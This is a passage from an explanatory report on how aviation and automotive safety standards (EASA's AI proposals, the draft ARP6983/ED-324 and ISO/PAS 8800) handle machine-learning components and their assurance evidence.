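These limits are not yet binding regulation. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to EASA's summary, the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It sets up a general framework, which a second proposal is meant to connect to the existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026.

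The formal proposal keeps the cautious approach. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says that it initially limits the criticality of AI systems and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. It also says that existing guidance does not fully address problems such as unintended behaviour and transparency.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA's conference paper takes the more flexible position that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

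EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more autonomous applications in which the human user may not be present. Such systems will be harder to cover by listing operating conditions, because their actions affect which conditions they meet next.

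The industry's own standard also stops at level C. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a statement of concerns from the joint committee, set out to explain how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The committee then began drafting ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. The version that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for a level higher than C.

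In place of traceable code, the draft relies on control of the data and development process and on measured performance. According to the presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance." This principle is workable for a component that makes frequent, visible errors, because engineers can count them and design the rest of the aircraft to tolerate them. It is much weaker for rare failures, because measuring their rate takes so many test hours.

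The standard is late, which suggests that agreement has been difficult. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

### Learned components in cars

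The automotive industry already has ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which excludes inadequate designs and so would leave out a typical neural network failure, such as not recognising a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware faults.

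Its scope includes deriving safety requirements for the AI component, the quality and completeness of the data, design measures that limit the effect of failures, and verification. Developers use the results as evidence in an assurance argument for the whole system. The scope does not mention structural coverage of the network.

In an assurance argument, a developer could offer explanations of a network's internal computation as evidence that the network has no unintended function. Borg had suggested something similar in 2019. His additions to the usual safety evidence included neuron coverage and a record linking every safety requirement to data as well as to code and tests. He also proposed a "safety cage", a separate monitor that rejects inputs unlike the training data so that the car can slow down and pull over.

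His analysis of one failure, a missed vehicle ahead, is a partial substitute for gap resolution. The possible causes include a bug in the training code or in the program that runs the network, an incorrect label, a type of example missing from the training data, and a monitor that failed to reject the input. Engineers can investigate each of these without explaining any weights. But the list also includes "normal" misclassification, which has no defect to correct. Engineers can also start this investigation only after they see the car miss a vehicle, whereas a coverage report can point them to unexamined code before a failure.
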